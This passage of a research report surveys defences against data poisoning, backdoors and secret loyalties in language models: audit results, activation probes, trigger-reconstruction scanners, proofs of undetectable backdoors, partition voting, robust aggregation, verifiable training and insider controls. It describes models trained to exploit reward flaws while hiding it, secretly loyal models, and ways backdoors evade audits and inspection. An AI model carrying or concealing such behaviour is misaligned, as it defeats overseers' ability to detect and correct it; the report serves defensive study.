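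Recent work finds that filtering the data is not a sufficient defence by itself. Companies therefore also have to examine the finished model.

### Questioning the model

In black-box testing, an auditor has no access to a model's weights and can only give it text and read its output. Lamerton and Roger used five black-box methods on their disloyal models, including asking directly, writing the start of the model's answer, and letting the model write the user's side of the conversation. Every method failed every time when the auditor didn't know which politician the model was loyal to, even if the auditor knew which circumstances would trigger the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts.

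Each figure rests on only 30 answers, so a zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in the auditors' conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so some of the failures may only mean that it was weak. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable, which would help auditors in one way, because a loyalty that appears more often is easier to catch.

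Auditors are better able to find a hidden objective when they can do more than converse with the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who had not been told about this objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each helped, and a real saboteur would try to delete the data.

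*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many different openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

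Tools for looking inside the models did worse than the best black-box tools, which is surprising after the 2025 exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to make good use of the evidence these tools brought up. The method of corruption, which a company can't choose, also mattered a great deal. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped much less on models trained on examples of the behaviour.

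In some ways 58% overstates the investigator's ability. The investigator knew there was something to find, it had ten guesses, and the test included no uncorrupted models that could have led to a false alarm. On the other hand, the investigator was again Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better.

### Looking inside

As a model processes text, it computes millions of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a score above 99% for probes on sleeper-agent models. This means that, given one prompt with the trigger and one without, a probe would rate the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time. The probes worked even when they were trained only on generic examples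 that did not contain the trigger.

However, the probe can only react when the trigger is present, so it won't detect the backdoor in an audit if nobody types the trigger. Probes therefore suit a running service, where they can raise an alarm when the saboteur uses the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody yet knows whether probes work on models trained to be deceptive in harder ways.

Disabling an internal feature that recognises a backdoor's trigger may leave the backdoor working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch in language.

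Attackers can also try to hide from this kind of inspection, but doing so can weaken or disable the attack. Hughes and colleagues trained corrupted models to keep their activations on normal prompts close to those of the original. This training ruined the largest model they tried. In the other models, the hostile-tone backdoor still worked about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it, but the training mostly prevented backdoors against refusals from working.

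### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who could recover the trigger from a model could type it in and see what happens. Microsoft built a scanner for this, based on three patterns in corrupted models. When the trigger is present, a corrupted model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied. Corrupted models also tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples and can be induced to repeat them. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly. The scanner extracts memorised text, looks for suspicious fragments and ranks them, without assuming anything about what the attacker wanted.

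*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is probably the best result so far for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the aim. But with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the backdoor's output varies, as insecure code does, and that it needs access to the model's weights.

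Other researchers have tested these regularities. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The memorised examples that the scanner relies on may rarely appear when the trigger is a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase.

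Researchers also disagree about how closely a phrase must match the trigger to set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports Microsoft, reporting that words other than the planted one also work and that their position in the prompt matters little. But Souly and colleagues found that their models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger. The difference may come from how each team trained its models. If so, a careful attacker could make a trigger more exact, and the backdoor would be harder for the scanner to find.

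Hughes and colleagues took a cruder approach. They inserted the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts each, then ranked these by how often each one produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which search for a harmful prompt step by step, never found the trigger but did find other phrases that got round the model's restrictions.

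The 14 successes are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real auditor would have to try the whole vocabulary, which is feasible for one token. But a list of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million two-token combinations, and testing each on 150 prompts would take more than 86 billion answers. In models that were easy to unlock, the trigger was also hard to pick out because ordinary words worked as well or better. In one case it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring the model's internal sensitivity. They also note that a model which almost any word can unlock is suspicious in itself, and a company would have good reason not to release it even if nobody had tampered with it.

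### Comparing the training records

The loss curve, a graph of a model's error during training, can reveal a crudely altered checkpoint but is poor at revealing poisoned data. In the 13-billion-parameter model, even if the error on the poisoned text had been five times the usual level, the average over the whole run would have risen by less than 0.001%. The poisoned data was also there from the start, so there is no clean curve to compare with. There seems to be no published test of whether loss curves can reveal poisoning.

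The closest method is POTS, which *BackFlush* (2026) describes. It takes checkpoints at intervals during training, trains each one briefly on clean data and measures how far the weights move. According to *BackFlush*, POTS treats poison from early in training as normal and misses backdoors added after the initial training. It would therefore not catch an outsider who poisons web data or an insider who waits until post-training.

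### Backdoors that no test can find

Some of these methods have a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the training of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They prove that if secure digital signatures exist, the attacker can add a backdoor that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find by querying the model.

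The construction makes the model check whether an input carries a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The attacker, who has the secret key, can add a valid signature to any input by altering it slightly. An auditor who found even one input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. Random tests were already unlikely to hit a three-word trigger, and even the best-chosen tests are no better than random ones at finding this backdoor.

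A second theorem covers an auditor who can also read the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model that relies on randomly chosen features, and the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used to choose them. The theorem assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to those used in modern cryptography, is hard to solve.

The first theorem means that no amount of black-box testing can certify a model from an untrusted developer as clean. It does not cover an auditor who reads the weights and might notice the mechanism for checking signatures. The second theorem has not been proved for large language models, and a company that generated its own random numbers, recorded them and could repeat the training exactly would catch the tampering it describes. Both theorems assume that the attacker controls the training, which a stranger posting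 documents on the web does not. Neither shows that the backdoors people actually plant in language models are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those in its test.

### Not knowing what to look for

Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about. They consider this realistic, and it is for an auditor who has a particular danger in mind, but the assumption mostly fails when nobody knows the saboteur's motive. A rival might want the model to write worse code, an activist might want to cause a public embarrassment, and a state might want the model to have a blind spot about that state's navy. A test for one of these won't reveal the others. One of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* makes the model disparage Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. It needs no special trigger word, so an auditor who doesn't already suspect that Musk is the target is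 unlikely to find it by searching for triggers.

The auditor's expectations also affected the results in *AuditBench*. One tool came with ready-made scenarios, mostly about high-stakes sabotage. With this tool, the investigator identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using plain chat. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare only 37 times with the tool, compared with 60 using plain chat.

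Lamerton and Roger's experiment comes closest to measuring how much knowing the motive helps detection. Knowing whom the model served raised detection from zero to as much as 17%, but knowing when the model would act on that loyalty did not help. An auditor without a suspect has to test many possible beneficiaries. Testing 100 of them in 100 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think such a search is too expensive even for moderately long lists. A large company could perhaps afford it, but the search could help only if the list included the actual beneficiary.

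Suspecting a particular culprit can also mislead an auditor. When the auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances, reviewers saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main corrupted models. But they also saw it in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before anyone had tampered with it, apparently because that model went along with extreme prompts in general. An auditor who suspects a particular culprit therefore needs to run the same test on an untouched model and with other politicians' names.

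Finding a real bias in a model doesn't prove that somebody planted it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a commercial model that consulted one person's views before answering certain political questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the model's developer, xAI, said this behavior was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

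Auditors can look for some warning signs without guessing the saboteur's motive. Microsoft's scanner is designed to detect triggers whatever their purpose. Hughes and colleagues found that several of their backdoors shifted the model's score on a truthfulness test by up to 10%, while other scores barely changed. But they found the shift by comparing each corrupted model with a clean one trained in the same way. Few auditors have a clean model for comparison, though a developer may have an earlier checkpoint that it trusts.

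### Forethought's research agenda

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, looks further ahead. Forethought worries most about a model that does AI research and secretly serves one person, because it could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The loyalty might always be active or be triggered by a password. Alternatively, a password might only remove the model's restrictions, and an insider could then use the model to corrupt later ones. Forethought thinks this last attack is less dangerous but may be much harder to prevent. It believes none of these attacks could be catastrophic until AI systems match human experts at AI research.

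The agenda sorts research by how well companies protect themselves:

- Under Plan A, a company audits its models, prevents anyone from swapping them and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data.
- Under Plan B, it does the same without the record.
- Under Plan C, it only audits.

Forethought suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C, where a saboteur could swap the model after the audit. Preventing that calls for access controls and signatures rather than better auditing. Forethought would therefore give only about 5% of additional research effort to Plan C, 55% to Plan B and 40% to Plan A.

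Forethought also wrote in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results, published in May, are evidence against this for a narrow loyalty. They leave the question open for the kind Forethought fears most, which would act all the time and give auditors many more chances to notice it.

In most of the proposed experiments, one team plants a loyalty in a model and another tries to find it. In one experiment, the defenders would plant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and see whether it also came to ignore the attackers' password, which the defenders wouldn't know. Others would let the attackers practise against the defenders' audit. If practice helps the attackers a lot, companies should keep the details of their audits from most of their staff. If the defenders can succeed only with a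 complete record of the training data, companies may need to start building systems to keep one long before the danger is real.

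## Which technical defences work whatever the saboteur wants?

An auditor who guesses wrongly about a saboteur's aim may miss the damage. Some defences don't require a guess, because they limit what any alteration can achieve or make alterations visible. A company can split its training data among many models, ignore extreme updates during training, keep records that anyone can check, and store copies that no single person can reach. Each defence works only under certain conditions, which a saboteur with the right access can break.

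### Splitting the data and taking a vote

An ordinary model learns from every poisoned example in its training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead divides the data into parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and combines the classifiers' votes. A fixed calculation on each example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which part it goes into, so inserting one poisoned example can't move the others and can affect only one vote.

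Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and 620 of the classifiers label a picture "cat", 300 label it "dog" and 80 label it something else. At worst, a poisoned example turns a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which cuts the lead by two. After 159 such changes, "cat" still wins by 461 to 459, while one more would produce a tie. So inserting or removing up to 159 examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain and whoever chose them. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the limit for replacements is 79.

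The company can calculate this margin even if its data is already poisoned. The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger wouldn't have fooled classifiers trained on clean data. It means that up to 159 changes to the data can't have altered the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

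The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier trains on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals after which the method still classified at least half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Average images per part | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
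|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None, as under half the answers were right |

Twenty examples are enough to train a classifier to recognise digits, but not photographs. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into more parts reduced both accuracy and robustness, because weak classifiers disagree and the winning class leads by fewer votes.

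The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every classifier can then learn from all the pictures, using labels only for those in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the classifications of half of the images withstood 392 false labels. It might suit a company that collects its own examples and pays outsiders to label them. The company has to know what the outsiders can alter, but it doesn't have to know their motives.

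### Why voting doesn't protect pre-training

When models trained on separate parts of the data vote on an answer, the number of changes the vote can withstand is never more than half the number of parts. To withstand the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, a company would need more than 500 parts, even if all its models agreed. Their largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those into 500 parts would leave about 520 million tokens for each model, which is far too little for a good language model of that size. Training might cost no more in total, since each model would process a small share of the data, but the company would have to run 500 models to answer every question. A stranger who can publish 250 documents can probably publish 2,500, and withstanding those would take more than 5,000 parts.

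A better voting method may not improve robustness to data poisoning much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when used with the most data-efficient learning method. Any large improvement would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

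Language model output is also hard to vote on. A classifier chooses from a short list, but 500 language models could give the same advice in 500 different wordings, leaving no majority. They could vote on one token at a time, but then every model has to wait for the others before each token. Each token also influences the ones after it, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the second.

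Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, offer what they call the first guarantees against data poisoning for generated text. The guarantees apply to fine-tuning, where small datasets can be enough. They divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call the wrong tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running all 500 copies in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, though enough GPUs working in parallel would remove the delay. But a backdoor already in the original model could influence every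 vote, because all 500 copies started from that model.

The guarantees are weaker for longer text. Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts. With the simplest voting rule, they could guarantee that one poisoned example would leave about the first six tokens of an answer unchanged. For nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token on average. A narrower guarantee, that an attacker couldn't induce one specified harmful reply, covered 20 to 25 tokens for one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens for nine examples. But the company has to name the harmful reply in advance, which again requires guessing what the saboteur wants.

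In practice, the vote may protect against more poisoning than can be proved mathematically. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, well beyond any guarantee, the most successful attack they tried worked 48.9% of the time on a single model but only 5.7% of the time on 20 models voting together. A different attack might succeed more often.

### Ignoring extreme updates

Large training runs commonly give each machine a copy of the model. Each machine calculates from its own share of the data how each weight should change and sends this update to the training program, which averages the updates. Suppose five machines send changes to one weight of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100. The mean is −19.2, so one bad machine has reversed the direction of the change, while the median is still 1.0.

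Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no rule which simply adds the updates together in fixed proportions can tolerate even one Byzantine fault. Robust aggregation therefore uses rules that extreme values can't dominate:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median separately for each weight.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, which gives about 0.97 in the example.
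- The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the position with the smallest total distance to all of them.
- Krum picks the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, and MultiKrum averages several of the best-placed updates.

Procedures such as Bulyan, bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing strengthen these rules. MultiKrum is popular because it usually works better than Krum, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

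The protection these rules give depends on how similar the honest machines' updates are. Bareilles and colleagues divide the squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average by the variance of the honest updates. If *f* of *n* machines are hostile, the worst-case ratio is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for any rule. With two hostile machines out of ten it is at least one third, and with four it is at least two. Even twice the variance is a tiny error when the honest updates are nearly identical, but when they vary a lot, a saboteur's updates can pass as normal variation. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) found in *A Little Is Enough* that small, well-chosen changes could get past all the defences that existed at the time.

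Honest updates differ most when the machines hold different kinds of data, as in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals or phones train a shared model without pooling their records. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that no method can guarantee a useful result once the hostile share of machines reaches 1/(2 + *B*²), where *B* measures how fast the honest machines' disagreement grows with the size of their average update. The limit is one half if *B* is 0, one third if it is 1 and one sixth if it is 2. The smallest error that any method can guarantee also rises steeply near the limit. For ten machines with *B* = 1, it is 21 times as large with three hostile machines as with one.

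A company that trains in its own data centre can shuffle its data at random, so that honest updates differ mostly by chance, but the size of the model may still be a problem. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under weak assumptions, the error of the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of √*d*, where *d* is the number of weights. For a billion weights, this worst-case factor is about 32,000. Krum compares every pair of updates, so ten times as many machines would need about 100 times as many comparisons.

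The largest models don't fit on one machine, so developers also split the layers of a model among several. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the next, and a corrupted result spreads down the line before there is any update to average. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) place trusted machines between the layers to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. They tested this on models of up to 4 billion parameters and with up to 176 machines. The method caught strong attacks more reliably than weak ones, which matters if the saboteur wants to make the model slightly worse instead of ruining it. It also needs a period without attacks at the start and a majority of uncompromised machines at each stage. Doing every calculation twice would be more certain but use half of the machines for checking.

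Robust aggregation doesn't help against a change that reaches every machine. If a saboteur alters the shared training code, all the updates shift together and none looks extreme. Poisoned web documents scattered at random through the data don't produce an outlier either. The method is therefore most useful when strangers contribute machines, and less useful to a company whose most likely saboteur works on the training code.

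### Recording where everything came from

Provenance records help when someone alters a file after the company has approved it. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file that matches it. OWASP recommends storing a hash for each entry in a dataset. If someone later replaces the image behind a listed web address, the downloaded file will no longer match its hash. OWASP also recommends recording a hash of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against it before each deployment.

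A digital signature adds proof of who approved the file, but signing only the weights is not enough. A model also needs configuration files, the code that runs it and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. A saboteur could change the model's behaviour by altering one of these, and the signature on the weights would still be valid. OWASP therefore advises checking all of them.

The records need protection too. One way is to hash every checkpoint, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Changing any checkpoint changes the root. If the company has given the root to an outside party, an administrator can still delete records but can't rewrite them unnoticed. This makes the records tamper-evident, but it doesn't stop someone from entering false information.

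A build record lists everything that went into a checkpoint, including the data, code, settings and hardware. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a small experiment with 437 such records. Each contained the chip model, driver, software versions and exact code version, and the program read the hardware details from the machine so that nobody had to type them in. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows the trouble a missing record causes. The researchers wanted to repeat the training of some published models, but the checkpoints came without their training settings, so they had to reconstruct the settings from the developer's old scripts.

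### Repeating the training

With complete records, an auditor can repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the auditor and the original trainer each build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints and compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree level by level, following the first branch whose hashes differ. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need about ten rounds to find the stretch of training where the runs first differ. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only that stretch.

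Repeating the whole run roughly doubles the computation. Repeating a random sample of steps takes much less, but is likely to find only widespread tampering. If someone altered 5% of the steps, repeating 100 random ones would have a 99.4% chance of revealing it. If they altered one step in 10,000, the chance would be 1%. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling in their setting because some attacks can damage training within a few steps. Swapping a checkpoint also breaks the sequence at only one point.

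Even honest repetitions of a training run may not match. Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different chips split long sums up in different ways, and the resulting discrepancies grow as training continues. Srivastava and colleagues found that three types of Nvidia GPU produced different weights from the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a repeat of a published training run for a 150-million-parameter model ended 1.15 units from the original on the researchers' measure of distance. Two of the researchers' own runs ended 1.12 units apart.

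If an auditor accepts weights that are only a close match, a dishonest trainer can exploit that tolerance. Researchers have shown that a trainer could forge the evidence in proof of learning, an earlier scheme that relied on approximate matches.

Exact repetition is possible, but it can slow training. On a single type of machine, the slowdown may be very small. In the experiment with 437 records, the software's deterministic mode gave identical weights each time without slowing the small training runs. When the trainer and auditor use different chips, Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer calculate with extra digits, round the results and record the close rounding decisions so that the auditor can copy them. This gave exact matches for models of up to 117 million parameters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model for which anyone can repeat every training step exactly on ordinary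 processors or on Nvidia or Apple chips. Its developers published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The model's main matrix calculations, however, ran several times slower than a standard version.

The computing overhead may fall. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one method for getting identical answers from a trained 8-billion-parameter model reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that another team cut the loss to about 34%. That team also helped extend the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would avoid the repetition, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs. All these demonstrations are far smaller than the largest commercial training runs.

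An exact match shows that the recorded data and code produced the weights. If the data contained a backdoor, the repeated run will reproduce it. Training verification can therefore rule out a secret swap or an unrecorded change, but it can't show that the recorded data and code were safe.

### How much of this developers use

The evidence on adoption is mostly expert judgement. OWASP describes work by a group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) on a common specification for signing models, and expects signing to become a major part of machine learning. Widespread signing would make it easier for customers to check a downloaded model, though they couldn't use the signature to find out what happened during training.

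Banerjee and Aarne think that infrastructure security, which includes tamper-proof logs, and the auditing of training data are both significantly underdeveloped. They doubt that the market alone will pay for them. Among other things, they recommend that NIST write voluntary security frameworks with concrete technical guidance for the whole life of an AI system. Their view fits Forethought's suspicion that leading companies only audit their models. Neither source is a survey, and companies may have protections they don't disclose. *OPEN-1B* calls its model the first fully auditable open-source language model, which suggests that as late as September 2026 outsiders could not fully verify even most openly published models.

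### Backups that one person can't destroy

Backups limit the loss from a deleted checkpoint, but only if no single person can delete them all. Suppose three administrators each have a 1% chance, an invented figure, of turning saboteur in a given year. If each can delete all three copies, the chance of losing everything is about 3%, compared with 1% for a single administrator. If each can delete only one copy, a different one for each, and they act independently, the chance is one in a million. That estimate is too low if the same state or rival might recruit all three.

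Some storage systems refuse to delete or overwrite a file for a fixed period, even if an administrator orders it. This protects against a stolen password as well as a dishonest employee, provided that nobody can shorten the period. The period has to be longer than sabotage is likely to stay hidden. In the fictional attack by Chinese intelligence that Banerjee and Aarne describe, nine months pass before anyone notices, so a company that kept copies for three months would have only corrupted ones left. A company that kept them for longer would still have to work out which copy to trust.

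Storing extra copies of a model costs money, but usually much less than retraining it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte, and the additional numbers needed to resume training can take up several times as much. The bigger drawback may be the risk to confidentiality, because each extra copy gives a thief another opportunity to steal the model.

Diverse redundancy means doing the same job in ways that are unlikely to fail together. In *Verde* (2025), several trainers run the same training job and a referee settles any disagreement. The method needs only one honest trainer, but the trainers must be unlikely to collude or suffer related faults, as they might if they all rented the same data centre. *Verde* also at least doubles the computing needed, and if all the trainers receive the same poisoned data, they will agree on a poisoned model.

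Diversity protects a system only in the ways its parts differ. Separate sites help against a fire, separate passwords help against sabotage by a single administrator, and a second data filter written by another team helps against someone who has quietly weakened the first.

### An authorised person who signs a bad change

Suppose an engineer whose job includes approving post-training data adds 900 poisoned conversations, about as many as Lamerton and Roger needed for a simple backdoor, and signs the dataset. The hashes match, the signature is valid, and the log is intact. A repeated training run produces exactly the same weights, and the backups preserve them. Voting could still limit the damage if the company used it, but withstanding 900 inserted examples would require splitting the training data into more than 1,800 parts.

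The log records whose key signed the data and when, which gives investigators a first lead, although someone else may have stolen the key. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to system prompts, feedback data and the rules that reward a model in training. The company then depends on the reviewer to read the conversations and recognise that something is wrong with them.

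## How can an organisation guard against its own staff?

A company can limit how much damage any one employee could do alone. Unlike dismissing every potential saboteur, this doesn't require knowing who they are or what they want.

### Limiting each person's access

Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires. The access token in the Amazon Q case broke this rule. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, and three of them, distributed at random, are saboteurs. If 600 people can change the training data, the chance that at least one saboteur can do so is about 49%. If only 30 people can, it is about 3%. The second figure is too low if a state is choosing whom to recruit, because it would approach people who have that access.

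Least privilege doesn't help when a saboteur needs the access for his job, as in the alleged sabotage at ByteDance. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among several people, so that an engineer who writes a change to the training code can't also approve and deploy it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise every model release and every change to datasets and data filters. They also want someone independent to check that the released model is the one the company approved.

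Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what AI companies can learn from personnel security, report that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Time-limited access makes it harder for permissions to build up. An engineer who has to repair a dataset might get four hours' permission to change it and have to ask again next time. Someone who stole her password could then do little on most days. An insider could still wait until he next had access, but his request would leave a record of when he had it.

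Organisations should also end people's access when they leave. *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that CISA has revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. For staff who leave involuntarily, the guide recommends removing physical and remote access according to the risk, recovering equipment and preventing the person from entering the building unescorted, according to Security Today. An AI company would also have to change any shared team passwords and look for programs the person has scheduled to run later.

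A company can't take back what a departing employee knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some algorithmic insights can be passed to an outsider in a brief conversation. The same is probably true of a data filter's weak points, so the company may have to change the filter if someone who built it leaves on bad terms.

### The two-person rule

The best-known form of two-person approval protects nuclear weapons. The US military requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works with one, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second control centre normally has to do the same before a missile will launch. The rule works whatever the motive, because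 an officer who is deluded, bribed or enraged still needs a second person.

An AI company can most easily apply a two-person rule to rare, well-defined acts, such as deleting the last backup or replacing the weights on its public servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states, would require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. One way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic key so that neither holder can use it alone. The standard would also require at least two authorised people to be present in the rooms that give access to these models. Anyone with a lower clearance would need an escort.

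The precedent is less useful for everyday research, because a reviewer may not know what a poisoned conversation looks like, whereas a missile officer knows what a valid launch order looks like. Suppose an engineer has hidden 900 poisoned conversations in a dataset of 50,000. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations at random has about an 84% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned, but she still has to recognise it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to check that data filters still catch them. A company could test its reviewers the same way to find out how much they miss.

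Researchers also make far more changes than missile crews do. If a company made 500 changes a day and each review took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 83 hours a day, or full-time work for about ten people. Busy reviewers would probably start approving changes without reading them. If 5% of the changes affected post-training data, the main training code or released weights, reviewing only those would take about four hours a day.

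The nuclear rule also differs in that it exists to prevent an unauthorised launch, so refusing to turn the switch is safe in that respect, whereas a refusal in a laboratory can do damage. A malicious reviewer could hold up an urgent repair for a week by asking for more tests. Under the NIST guidance on which Thiergart and colleagues build, organisations should also consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response. A company could let one person shut a system down but require two to alter or restart it, though a saboteur might then abuse the power to shut it down.

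### When two people conspire

Two people can defeat the rule by working together. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make this harder. Suppose two members of a ten-person team are conspiring. If one of them writes a change and can choose its reviewer, he will choose the other. If a computer picks the reviewer at random from the other nine members, his accomplice has a one in nine chance of being picked.

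He could withdraw the change and resubmit it in the hope of being assigned the accomplice. After six attempts, he would have about a 51% chance of getting the accomplice at least once. The company should therefore send a resubmitted change back to its first reviewer. Requiring two different reviewers would ensure that at least one was honest, but it would double the time spent on reviews, and the honest reviewer could still miss the problem.

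An accomplice may not share the saboteur's motive. RAND describes how a recruiter can persuade someone to do something that seems minor, such as copying a file, and then threaten to report them unless they continue. An employee in this position needs to be able to ask for help early. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report whether they have confidential channels for staff who believe somebody is targeting them. Few people will use such a channel if they expect to lose their job for it.

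### Executives

Two reviewers who work for the same manager may both approve a change because the manager tells them to. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives may override security controls and also influence the reviews meant to restrain them. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of concentrated power without accountability. These cases show that senior people can get others to take part in serious wrongdoing, but they provide little evidence of how likely an executive is to corrupt a model.

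The nuclear precedent doesn't help with this problem, because the two-person rule binds the missile crews but not the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

Senior people can also get exceptions to the rules. SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. SecureWorld presents this as an example of risk without malice, but a saboteur in a senior post could also use an exception.

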